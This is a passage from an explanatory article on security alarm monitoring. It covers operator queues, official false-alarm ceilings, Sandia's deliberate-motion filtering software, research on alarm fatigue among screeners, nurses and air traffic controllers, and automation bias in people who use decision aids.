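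Prioritizing alarms helps more, but Bandlow and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't include it. Suppose a rule moves an alarm to the top of the list when a second sensor confirms it, as the rule for the side door did with the corridor sensor. The operator finishes the current alarm and then turns to the confirmed one. At 70 alarms an hour, the average time to a decision on confirmed alarms falls from 360 seconds to about 84, as long as only a few alarms are moved up. If the second sensor misses a burglar, the first sensor's alarm stays in the long queue.

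Operators' other duties take time away from assessing alarms. The DOE standard lists radio traffic, access control and issuing equipment among the jobs that sites tend to give alarm operators because they are always at their desks. If these interruptions lengthen the average assessment from 45 to 60 seconds, the delay at 40 alarms an hour doubles from 90 to 180 seconds.

Control rooms have a poor record of matching people to equipment. Keval and Sasse (2010), in *Not the Usual Suspects*, observed work in 13 CCTV control rooms and interviewed 13 managers and 38 operators. They found too many cameras, too few operators, badly configured equipment, poor recordings and systems that did not work together. Earlier researchers had described the same failures, but control room design had not improved in the previous decade.

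That study is now sixteen years old and concerned CCTV operators in general, so it doesn't establish how many alarms a person can handle or a safe number of cameras per operator. But it is field evidence of a pattern that the calculations help explain. Each new camera has its own budget and a visible benefit, while the delay it adds is spread across all the other alarms and isn't counted in anyone's budget.

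### Official ceilings on alarm rates

Some US agencies publish targets for how many alarms a sensor or a stretch of fence should produce. The best known is in the NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997), a guide for nuclear sites. Its design goal is no more than one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day, where a zone is normally at most 100 metres long. Here the NRC, like the Department of Defense, uses "false alarm" to mean an alarm without a known cause.

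| Source | Outdoors | Indoors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC guide | One false and one nuisance alarm per zone per day | No figure | Design goal in voluntary guidance |
| DOE standard, rated "fair" | One alarm every 8 hours | One every 240 hours | Point on a rating scale |
| DOE standard, rated "excellent" | One every 48 hours | One every 4,800 hours | Point on a rating scale |
| Department of Defense design standard | | Three nuisance alarms and one false alarm a month per sensor | Requirement for military buildings |

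The figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. The DOE standard lets each site decide whether to count alarms by sensor, by zone or by some other group, and a site could improve its rating by choosing a smaller group.

An internal review, the NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*, called the agency's 1997 guide "technically out of date". A draft replacement, *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), kept the same two limits. The 1997 version was still current in September 2026, according to the NRC's list of guides, *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*.

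Meeting the NRC's goal would nearly eliminate the queue on an ordinary day. A site 400 metres square has 16 zones, so it could have 32 such alarms a day, or 1.3 an hour. Bandlow and colleagues' hypothetical site of the same size had between 8 and 85 times as many. But because the goal is a daily average per zone, it also allows a quiet month followed by a night with hundreds of alarms. A contract that sets a ceiling should therefore also set a limit for the worst hour.

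A ceiling set before installation is also partly a guess. The NRC guide recommends collecting data for the first year, because nuisance alarm rates depend heavily on the place and the type of sensor, and then setting rates for the particular site. After that, the DOE standard suggests comparing each sensor's daily rate with its own weekly average and standard deviation. In its example, a sensor averages 28.7 unresolved alarms an hour with a standard deviation of about 9. A day at 60 an hour would be more than three standard deviations above normal, and a technician should look for a loose connection or a new tree branch before anyone touches the threshold. (A sensor with 28.7 alarms an hour has other problems, too.)

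### Filtering alarms by deliberate motion

Sandia and a small company, Management Sciences Inc., have tried to reduce false alarms without missing more intruders, by adding information about how things move. Their software, Deliberate Motion Analytics, combines data from several sensors that cover the same area, such as radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and thermal cameras with video analytics.

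*Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) explains how deliberate motion analytics works. Each sensor runs at high sensitivity and produces detections, many of them from rain or grass. The software joins detections from different sensors into tracks when they are close together in space and time, then examines the position, direction and speed of each track. It raises an alarm only if a track shows deliberate movement towards the site. Raindrops produce scattered detections and a bush moves back and forth in place, but a person walking from the tree line towards the fence produces a track that continues in that direction.

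Deliberate Motion Analytics is more flexible than the rule for the side door, which always needed both sensors to go off. It can require the sensors to agree in some conditions and accept either one in others. For example, a camera facing the sun may not detect a person whom the radar can still detect.

*Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)* (Russell, 2023) reports results from a rainstorm at a site with two fences. Radar and video analytics produced about 5,000 alarms that day, while the combined system produced no nuisance alarms. Five thousand alarms a day is about 208 an hour, so at 45 seconds each, three operators would have worked almost without a break to assess them all.

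The other tests covered different ground and weather:

| Test | Alarms from the separate sensors | Nuisance alarms after filtering | Detection of intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fence perimeter, July to December 2015 | Over 150,000 | 1 | Exceeded DOE requirements |
| Desert beyond the fence, 28 hours | Over 150,000 | 0 | Exceeded DOE requirements |
| Cook nuclear plant, shore of Lake Michigan, 61 hours in early 2022 | Thousands | None from weather or waves; too many from wildlife | Exceeded requirements except for runners |
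| Waterford nuclear plant, 15 days in August 2022 | Thousands from rain, hundreds from birds | None from rain; fewer than one a day from birds | Exceeded requirements where the radar had a clear view |

The six-month result is the strongest evidence on nuisance alarms. One alarm in 184 days means the true average at that site was very probably below one a month. The desert test's lack of nuisance alarms is weaker evidence, since a system that averaged two and a half a day would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in 28 hours. The Cook test shows two limits of the idea. Animals also move deliberately, and the radar there was too slow to follow a running person properly.

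*Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) reports that in the tests beyond the fence, the system detected all 35 attempts by each of four kinds of intruder: walkers, runners, people crawling on hands and knees, and people crawling on their stomachs. (SMRs are small modular reactors.) If the true detection probability were below 92%, 35 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. This meets the NRC's benchmark of 90% detection at 95% confidence, for which *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026) gives 30 successes out of 30 as sufficient. Sandia also ran 576 tests on a mock-up of a small reactor site and reports that the system exceeded DOE's requirements there.

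Drones were harder to detect. Over 95 flights, combining each of three radars with a receiver that picks up drone radio signals cut nuisance alarms from 33–509 a day to 2–4. Detection also improved, but only to 42%, 67% and 88%, depending on the radar, so the worst combination still missed more than half the drones despite producing few nuisance alarms.

These results make a good case for filtering outdoor sensors. However, Sandia helped develop the software and ran the tests, and most of the intruders followed planned paths. In July 2024, the NRC told Sandia it wanted an assessment of whether an intruder could exploit weaknesses in the software that these tests had missed. Under the Russell plan, teams from several agencies study how the system works and then try to get through it unnoticed. Sandia scheduled the assessment to finish in June 2026. It expected to restrict the report and possibly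 classify part of it, so an ordinary buyer may never learn what the teams found.

### What the operator no longer sees

Russell describes a radar screen during a light shower with about 100 nuisance alarms and one real one, and considers it unrealistic to expect an operator to find the intruder, though an unfiltered system makes this possible in theory. In such weather, the filter hides only detections the operator couldn't have used. On a calm night, however, the separate sensors may produce only a few detections, and an operator might well want to look at the one that stopped behind the generator.

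An intruder might avoid forming a deliberate track by moving very slowly, stopping often or following the path of an animal, and the operator would then have nothing to assess. The published tests do not show how well these methods work, so anyone planning to rely on the filter should try them at the site.

When the software raises an alarm, it closes an electrical contact, as older sensors do, and a camera turns to the place. This signal makes the software easy to connect to existing alarm screens. But the contact has only two states, so the operator can't see from it whether both sensors tracked the person clearly or one of them barely did. The software also can't determine why somebody is walking towards the fence. A maintenance worker crossing the grass with a toolbox moves as deliberately as a saboteur, so the operator still has to work out which one it is.

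A broken sensor is a further problem, because the alarm screen can show no more alarms than usual even when the filter has lost half of its information. Horowitz raises the case of an attacker who disables a sensor with a single act. The sensor's failure could itself serve as an alarm, but the operator would have to locate the attack without that sensor. The NRC's usual zones of up to 100 metres help narrow down the location, whereas Sandia designed the software to monitor a site's whole perimeter. Horowitz thinks the lack of separate zones is very likely to affect whether the NRC accepts the software.

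A designer can give some of this information back and keep most of the benefit. The screen could show which sensors are working and which contributed to an alarm, and the system could store the separate detections so that an investigator can later see what the filter discarded. The operator should also be able to bring up the unfiltered detections for one stretch of fence, for example after a patrol reports a hole in it.

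## Keeping operators responsive when most alarms are false

An operator with plenty of time can still stop responding properly to alarms. The landlord's 119 forced-door alarms a year come to about two a week, so no queue forms, but 100 of the 119 are false. After a few months, alarm fatigue, also called the cry-wolf effect, may lead the operator to close each new alarm without opening the video.

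The word "fatigue" is a little misleading, because people ignore alarms for several reasons. An operator may distrust the sensor, have too many other alarms to deal with, or be tired at the end of a night shift. An operator may also have correctly judged that the next alarm is probably false. A break helps with tiredness but won't change that judgment.

### From cancelled shocks to hospital monitors

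The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* made the effect of false alarms a subject of research in the 1980s. In his experiments, volunteers expected an electric shock, learned that it was cancelled, and then faced the same threat again. Signs of fear, such as a raised heart rate, were weaker the second time. The experiments show how false alarms weaken the response to later warnings, but not how often people ignore warnings at work.

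In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered all or none. A more urgent alarm or a harder main task changed the response rate only modestly, so in this experiment the share of true alarms seems to have mattered more than the workload.

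Matching, which means answering the same share of alarms as are true, is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike. Suppose 75% of alarms are true, and a wrong response is as bad as a wrong dismissal. An operator who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while one who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Ignoring some alarms makes sense only if the operator can tell which ones to ignore. When a missed threat does far more harm than an unnecessary check, as it usually does in security, answering every alarm can be best even if most are false.

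The best-known field evidence comes from hospitals. In 2014, Barbara Drew and colleagues reported that bedside monitors in five intensive care units with 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days, including about 187 audible alarms per bed each day. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. In 2015, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues reviewed videos of nurses working in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly to an alarm when there had been more alarms needing no action in the previous two hours. But nurses with many alarms were probably also busier, so the delay could come from overload as well as from distrust of the alarms.

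### What airport screeners did with true alarms

A 2020 experiment by David Huegli, Sarah Merks and Adrian Schwaninger separated some of these causes by testing 122 professional airport screeners. They searched simulated X-ray images of cabin bags for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. A bare explosive has no detonator, battery or wires, so it often looks like a harmless organic lump. Software drew a red frame around anything that might be explosive, and the screener decided whether the bag needed a further search. *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from CASRA, the Swiss research centre behind the study, describes the experiment in detail.

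The researchers compared three settings of the software. The third imitated an airport that switches the system on for only a quarter of bags, chosen by risk.

| Setting | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Positive predictive value | Alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like current equipment | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% |

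With the first setting, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. The software alone would have caught 86% of the bare explosives, so adding a person made detection worse. But screeners found 79% to 88% of complete bombs, even with the setting that marked only 21% of explosives, because they had learned to recognise the parts of a bomb and did not depend on the red frame.

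Comparing the first and third settings helps to separate the causes. The third produced a quarter as many false alarms for the same number of harmless bags, yet screeners followed almost the same share of its alarms. They apparently responded to the proportion of alarms that were real rather than the number of false ones. Overload is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, at least in a test of limited length.

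Low compliance (acting as an alarm suggests) in the last column of the table does not prove alarm fatigue. A perfect screener would also follow 30% of the alarms when 30% are real, and 50% when half are. An operator who dismisses 84% of the landlord's alarms may therefore be making no mistakes. The evidence of a problem is the true alarms that screeners dismissed. They did not dismiss alarms at random, since they followed true ones more often than false ones and cleared most of the false ones. That avoided many unnecessary searches, but they missed too many explosives.

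An alarm is less likely to be correct at a real checkpoint than in the experiment. According to CASRA, only 1–2% of X-ray images contain explosives, and nearly all of these are simulated explosives that airports and authorities use as tests. If 1.5% of images contained explosives, the first setting would have a positive predictive value of about 6%, and the second about 15%.

### Does distrust explain it?

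*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) tested 100 screeners on bombs hidden inside laptops and other electronic devices. Two of the three groups had software with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 9%, and about a quarter of its alarms were true. Screeners ignored 42% of the true alarms when the device lay in its own tray and 54% when it was inside a packed bag. Distrust may not be the reason, because their answers to a trust questionnaire did not predict how often they followed an alarm.

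The odds were the same with the tray and with the bag, so the difference came from how hard the image was to judge. When screeners could not see a bomb inside the red frame, many concluded there wasn't one. A building owner is unlikely to discover this problem by asking operators whether they trust the system.

*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with easier conditions, using ordinary bombs and software whose alarms were correct 48 times out of 80. Screeners found 90–93% of the bombs, although the software marked only 75% of them. They performed this well even though they rated their trust in the software at only about 3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

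Tiredness is harder to study in a laboratory session of about an hour. European rules require airport screeners to take a break of at least ten minutes after 20 minutes of continuous screening. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested longer periods in a four-month field study, part of the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. Screeners who worked for up to an hour kept up their hit rate when the load was low or average. When the load was high, they sped up and found fewer threats as time went on. Breaks therefore matter most in a busy control room.

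### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Air traffic control also produces many false alarms, but the best field study found no cry-wolf effect. Conflict alerts warn a controller that two aircraft may come too close together. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data around 495 of these alerts and classified 45% as false, with rates between 28% and 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. The team's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covers five centres and adds that higher false alert rates were not associated with more cases of aircraft getting too close.

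The most convincing explanation is that the controllers were already watching the aircraft. They often changed a flight path before the alert sounded, so for them it was a backup to their own judgment. A screener looking at a bare explosive has little except the red frame to go on. The controllers also complied less with alerts about conflicts that were hard to visualise, which supports this explanation.

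The controllers' alerts were also much more likely to be true, with more than half true compared with 30% in the worst airport settings. The comparison between centres covers only a moderate range of false alert rates, so it can't show what would happen if 99% were false. Rates that high do occur. At one West African control centre, experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts from eleven months as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). The full paper, *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), warns that controllers may also start to disregard other alerts that have the same sound. A building with an unreliable sensor could avoid that by giving the sensor's alarms a different sound from the panic button's.

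An unanswered alert is also weak evidence of neglect. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many alerts were very brief. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) used alert duration and response timing to estimate that 62% of conflict alerts between high-altitude flights were nuisances. This figure is higher than the one from Wickens and colleagues partly because it includes accurate alerts that gave controllers no new information.

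An operator in a building falls somewhere between these two groups. Nobody was watching the side door before the alarm, so the operator has no earlier observations to go on. But clear video of a cleaner with a bucket is easy to judge, just as a complete bomb is for a trained screener. Alarm fatigue is likely to do the most harm when most alarms are false and the operator cannot check them well, for example when fog obscures the camera's view or a gun detector has marked a dark object for half a second.

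### Guards, shop staff and police get tired of alarms too

Responders also learn how often an alarm is real, and they usually have less information than the operator. *A systematic review of tagging as a method to reduce theft* cites a study in which shop staff responded to only 18% of 4,000 alarms from theft tags at the exit. When they did respond, they usually did not compare the customer's goods with the receipt. In some shops, up to 93% of alarms were false, often because a cashier had forgotten to remove a tag. Staff also had a good reason to hesitate, since stopping an honest customer embarrasses both of them.

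False burglar alarms are at least as common. SecurityWorldMarket's *Reducing false alarms burden demands scalable solutions* (2025) cites a survey in which 62% of owners of home security systems reported at least one false alarm a year. The survey was for a white paper on video monitoring, which the survey firm wrote with a company that sells video software. US estimates usually put the false share of burglar alarm calls to police above 90%. Seattle police counted about 13,000 alarm calls in 2023 and linked fewer than 4% to a confirmed crime that led to a report or an arrest. Some of the rest, though probably not many, may have been real attempts that left no trace by the time officers arrived.

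Many police forces have responded to false alarms by asking for evidence before they attend, a policy known as verified response. Since October 2024, Seattle's police have required evidence such as video, audio, a panic alarm or a witness before they attend a burglar alarm. British forces generally expect an intruder alarm to be confirmed, for instance by a second detector, and can stop responding to a site after repeated false alarms.

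Verification moves the checking from police officers to operators or private guards. Suppose the landlord's operator correctly judges 90% of real alarms and 90% of false ones. If the operator checks every alarm before calling, the police hear about 17 real break-ins and 10 false ones a year, instead of 19 and 100. The positive predictive value of a call rises from 16% to 63%, which gives officers a much better reason to hurry. However, two real break-ins a year go unreported, and each check delays the call.

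Since December 2000, Salt Lake City's police have generally waited for a private guard or another witness to confirm a burglar alarm. The city reported that alarm calls to police fell by about 90% and that officers reached other urgent calls sooner. Critics in the alarm industry predicted more burglaries, but the economists Erwin Blackstone, Simon Hakim and Brian Meehan concluded in 2020 that burglary had fallen and police performance had improved. The drop in calls follows almost directly from the rule. The effect on burglary is much less certain, because burglary rates in one city change for many reasons. The result also depends on having enough private guards to send. In a town without them, police calls could fall while some real break-ins get no response.

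### Fewer false alarms

Removing the causes of false alarms has the fewest drawbacks of any remedy. If 60 of the landlord's 100 false alarms come from one door that doesn't latch, repairing it doubles the positive predictive value from 16% to 32% without making the system miss any burglars. Someone can notice that pattern only if the operator records the cause of each alarm.

Raising the threshold is a less attractive way to reduce false alarms because the detector then misses more threats. In the 2020 airport experiment, participants complied more with alarms at the setting with fewer false alarms, but the software marked only 60% of explosives at that setting, compared with 86% at the other. Both settings had a d′ of about 1.9, so they represent the same detector at different thresholds. A better detector can reduce false alarms without missing more explosives. CASRA expected scanners based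 on computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image, to bring false alarm rates below 5%.

Even that would leave most alarms false. With a hit rate of 80%, a false alarm rate of 5% and explosives in 1.5% of images, about 20% of alarms are real. According to the white paper that SecurityWorldMarket reported on, video analytics can cut unnecessary alerts by more than half. If that were true and no detections were lost, the landlord's figure would rise only to about 28%. A site where threats are rare needs other remedies as well.

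### Graded alarms

A graded alarm indicates how likely it is to be real, for example with "danger" for a confident detection and "warning" for a doubtful one. In theory, this helps people concentrate on the right alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that the corridor sensor confirms 15 of the landlord's 19 real alarms and 10 of the 100 false ones. Then 60% of the 25 confirmed alarms are real. The other 94 alarms include 4 caused by burglars, but an operator who learns that 96% of them are false may never look at them.

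Experiments with graded alarms have been disappointing so far. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared plain and graded alarms in a simulated subway checkpoint. When the software was right 70% or 80% of the time, people detected forbidden items about equally well with either type, with no significant difference. When it was right 90% of the time, people did worse with graded alarms than with plain ones, and worse than the software alone (a d′ of 1.87 against 2.56). The study had only 18 students, six at each accuracy level, so this result is too tentative to design around. Colcombe's dissertation on alerts for aircraft conflicts found that more false alarms worsened people's other work and that graded alerts did not make up for it.

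Neither experiment gave operators a queue of alarms. Sorting alarms by likelihood can shorten the wait for the probable ones, as the earlier calculation for confirmed alarms showed, even if it doesn't improve operators' judgment. That is reason enough to grade alarms in a busy monitoring centre, though the benefit is doubtful in a quiet one.

### Telling operators how often the system is wrong

There is little evidence that telling operators the error rates improves detection, though it seems only fair and may prevent some misunderstandings. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked 70 people recruited at a university to find mines in sonar images with the help of software. The software had a false alarm rate of 12% in one block of images and 24% in another, and the researchers told half the participants which rate to expect.

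The informed participants trusted the software more, and their willingness to report a mine stayed steady when the false alarm rate changed, while the uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the software did. But the informed group was not significantly better at distinguishing mines from harmless objects, and both groups were slightly worse at this with the higher false alarm rate than they had been without any software.

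Half of these images contained a mine, so 79–87% of the alarms were true. The experiment can't establish what happens when an operator learns that 99% of alarms are false. The screeners in the 2022 airport experiment come closer, because they knew the software's hit and false alarm rates and still ignored about half of the true alarms. (That experiment had no uninformed group, so they might have done even worse without the information.)

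The landlord's operator would learn far more from "about one in six of these alarms is a break-in" than from a false alarm rate of 1%. Knocton and colleagues also suggest testing the positive predictive value instead of error rates. But if people match how often they respond to the odds that an alarm is real, as Bliss and colleagues found, an accurate "one in a hundred" could encourage an operator to ignore nearly every alarm. Operators therefore need to be told at the same time what could happen if they miss a real alarm.

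### Feedback

Feedback works better than disclosure, at least when the system is worth following. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students sort faulty products from good ones by the length of a bar. Working alone, the students had a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. Half then got an aid more sensitive than they were (d′ of 2.6), and half got a less sensitive one (d′ of about 1.05).

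| Aid | d′ without feedback | d′ with feedback after each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the students | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Worse than the students | 1.6 | 1.6 |

With feedback, students who had the better aid performed nearly as well as the aid itself. Those with the worse aid would have done better to ignore it, but they partly followed it even with feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate and feel they should both listen to it and contribute something.

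Half of the products in that task were faulty, so the students saw many examples of both faulty and sound ones. The landlord's operator would see a real break-in once every 19 days on average, and an operator watching a school's gun detector might never see a gun. These operators would mostly learn from feedback that the alarms were false, which would make them less responsive. Planted test images can supply some true alarms. Feedback on real events is still worth collecting, particularly when a guard finds a forced lock after the operator has dismissed the alarm, because otherwise the operator may never learn of the mistake.

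### Fixed instructions when most alarms are false

The airport researchers recommend taking the decision away from the screener when the positive predictive value is below 0.5. Every bag that triggers an alarm then goes to a second search, in which staff test it for traces of explosives or open it. Huegli and colleagues repeated the advice in 2025, partly because a red frame in the wrong place can distract screeners from a knife elsewhere in the bag. In many countries, the equipment already diverts such bags automatically.

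None of these experiments included a group given the fixed instruction, so the recommendation rests on reasoning and earlier research. The reasoning is sound for explosives, because the software detected more bare explosives than the screeners sent for a search, and a second search does little harm to an innocent passenger. The number of searches also has to be manageable. Searching 20% of bags would slow a checkpoint severely, while simulations suggest that searching 5% needs no extra staff.

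A threshold of 0.5 would cover almost every security system with rare threats, including the landlord's doors at 16% and the school district's gun detector at 0.9%. For these systems, the designer mainly has to decide what the fixed instruction should be. "Call the police for every alarm" would send officers to 100 harmless events a year at the landlord's buildings. "Open the video, check the corridor sensor and record the cause" takes about 45 seconds per alarm, or an hour and a half a year for all 119 alarms. This instruction requires the operator to look at every alarm but lets them judge what happened.

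At a monitoring centre with 80 alarms an hour, following the same instruction would take up all of one operator's time. Operators would soon ignore it to keep up, so the centre would have to hire more people or reduce the number of alarms before it could expect anyone to comply.

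## Keeping operators from accepting wrong alarms and missing what the system misses

An operator who opens the video for every alarm can still agree with the software too readily. Suppose the software labels the person at the side door "intruder". The operator sees somebody with a bucket, assumes the software has picked up something else, and sends the police to confront a cleaner. Psychologists call this an error of commission. An error of omission happens when the system misses a threat and the operator therefore misses it too. For example, a burglar might climb through a window with no sensor, in full view of a camera, while the operator waits for an alarm. Both are forms of automation bias, because the operator repeats the system's error.

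Complacency is a lapse in monitoring. An operator who no longer glances at the cameras because the software has been reliable for months is complacent, even on a night when nobody breaks in. The operator who saw the bucket was paying attention but deferred to the software anyway. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems in which attention is important. It found complacency when several tasks competed for people's attention, and it found both problems in experts as well as novices. It concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias.

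### Students with an unreliable assistant

The best-known experiments on these errors used students and a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier and others in the 1990s, describes how 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

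| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them. On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, judging that 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

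The aid still improved the total score. With it, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, it would have stopped helping if it had failed on about one event in five, assuming the students had not become more careful. This calculation does not suit a security system, where eleven more correct responses to harmless events would not make up for one overlooked burglar.

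In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Having a second person made no significant difference to either error, although that person also had arithmetic problems to solve. Neither telling students that they must check every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each one helped significantly. Explaining the two errors beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6, but had no effect on missed events. This is a partial exception to Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training.

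The participants were students working for course credit, and their wrong answers harmed nobody. They could also find the right answer by checking a gauge, while an operator may look carefully at a dark, blurred video and still not know what it shows.

### Do operators look, or do they defer?

Skitka considered two explanations for errors of commission. People may not look at the other information, or they may look but give the automated advice more weight. Opening the video automatically helps only operators who would not otherwise have looked at it.

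Face-matching experiments provide some of the best evidence on this problem. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some pairs were labelled with an earlier decision that the faces belonged to the same person or to different people. The labels did not change how well the volunteers could tell matching from non-matching pairs, but they shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale, which the campaign site Privacy SOS explains is the difference between "I am not sure" and "I am somewhat certain" that the faces match. The volunteers apparently looked at the faces as carefully as they did without labels, but needed less evidence to agree with the label.

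The labels influenced the volunteers to a similar degree whether they believed a computer or a person had made the earlier decision, so this kind of deference is not specific to machines. The result also suggests that the two reviewers the EU requires for a face match should not see each other's answers.

It is not necessarily a mistake for an operator to need less evidence to accept a match once the software has reported it. In this invented example, 90% of the matches the software reports are correct, and an operator working alone has a d′ of 2 and so is right about 84% of the time. The table shows what happens if the operator lowers the threshold for agreeing with a reported match.

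| How the operator treats a reported match | Correct matches accepted | Wrong matches accepted | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the software's answer | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Needs somewhat less evidence to agree | 93% | 31% | 91% |
| Needs much less evidence to agree | 98% | 54% | 93% |
| Accepts every match | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The third row shows the highest accuracy this operator can reach, yet the operator still accepts more than half of the wrong matches. An operator who accepts wrong matches may therefore be combining the two sources of information as well as anyone could, but the landlord shouldn't treat the operator's agreement as independent confirmation. The table also weights both kinds of mistake equally. If a wrong match could get a stranger arrested, the operator should demand more evidence than in the third row, even though they will be right slightly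 less often overall.

Real people seem to combine the information less well than this. In Carragher and Hancock (2022), *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, people worked with a simulated face recognition system that was more than 90% accurate. They were more accurate than they had been alone, but less accurate than the system on its own. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that people working alone judged correctly more than 89% of the time, and they overruled many of its correct decisions.

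A later experiment points to a risk in simply telling operators to be sceptical. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, gave 160 people the decisions of a simulated system that was 95% accurate. The more people trusted automation, the more they improved with the system's help, because it was usually right. On average, participants again did worse than the system alone, though a few corrected all its errors and got every answer right.

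Most laboratory tests contain far more non-matching faces than a real entrance would. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) used face pairs of which only 10% were mismatches, along with the decisions of a real system that made no errors on them. No participant was as accurate as the system. People who saw only its decision, without a similarity score, were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

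*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people relied more on the algorithm's decision when a mask made the face harder to recognise. A hood or poor lighting at the side door would probably have the same effect. The operator would then defer most to the software on the images where it may be least reliable.

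### A red frame in the wrong place

A wrong alarm can also hide a real threat by drawing attention to something else. Huegli and colleagues designed their experiment with airport screeners to test this. The software searched only for explosives, but the screeners also had to find guns and knives. They found most ordinary bombs despite modest trust in the software. The experiment tested 112 professional screeners, and the analysis covered 99 after excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six with incomplete data.

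Each screener judged 534 X-ray images, with 15 seconds for each. There were bombs in 64 of them, guns in 32 and knives in 32. The software put a red frame around 48 of the bombs, a hit rate of 75%, and raised 32 wrong alarms, a false alarm rate of 7%. Only the location of the wrong alarms differed between the groups:

| Group | Where the 32 wrong frames appeared | Bombs found |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | On harmless bags | 93% |
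| Misplaced frames | On bags with a gun or knife, but around another object | 92% |
| Mixed | Half on harmless bags, half misplaced | 90% |

Knife detection rates were about 8 percentage points lower in the two groups with misplaced frames. The effect on guns, which are larger and easier to recognise, was less clear. Bomb detection did not differ significantly between the groups. The screeners may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the red frame, though they did not answer faster.

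Only half of the knife images in the misplaced-frame group had a misplaced frame. If all the extra misses occurred on those images, detection there fell by about 16 points. The mixed group missed about as many knives, although only a quarter of its knife images had misplaced frames. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the misplaced-frame group, unlike those in the mixed group, could learn that a misplaced frame always meant a weapon elsewhere in the bag.

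At an airport, misplaced frames would be much less common. If the software's false alarms fell at random, only about 7% of bags with a knife would have a misplaced frame, so the overall loss would be around one point. But the researchers expect each misplaced frame to do more harm at a real checkpoint, because weapons are rarer there and screeners are less prepared to find one.

In a school corridor, a gun detector could draw a rectangle around an umbrella, and the operator could correctly dismiss the alarm without noticing somebody holding a knife at the edge of the picture. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens with security cameras, but checking the rest of the picture before closing an alarm takes only a few seconds.

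### Were the screeners complacent?

Huegli and colleagues do not think the screeners were complacent. In their view, nobody can become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are correct. The screeners also followed correct alarms far more often than wrong ones, so they were evidently examining what was inside the frame. They followed fewer wrong alarms in the group where every wrong frame was misplaced, which suggests they were adapting to the software's errors.

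The bombs without a red frame support this argument. The screeners found 90% of all the bombs, so they must have found at least 60% of the unmarked ones, even if they found every marked one. Operators who had left the search to the software would have found far fewer of the unmarked bombs.

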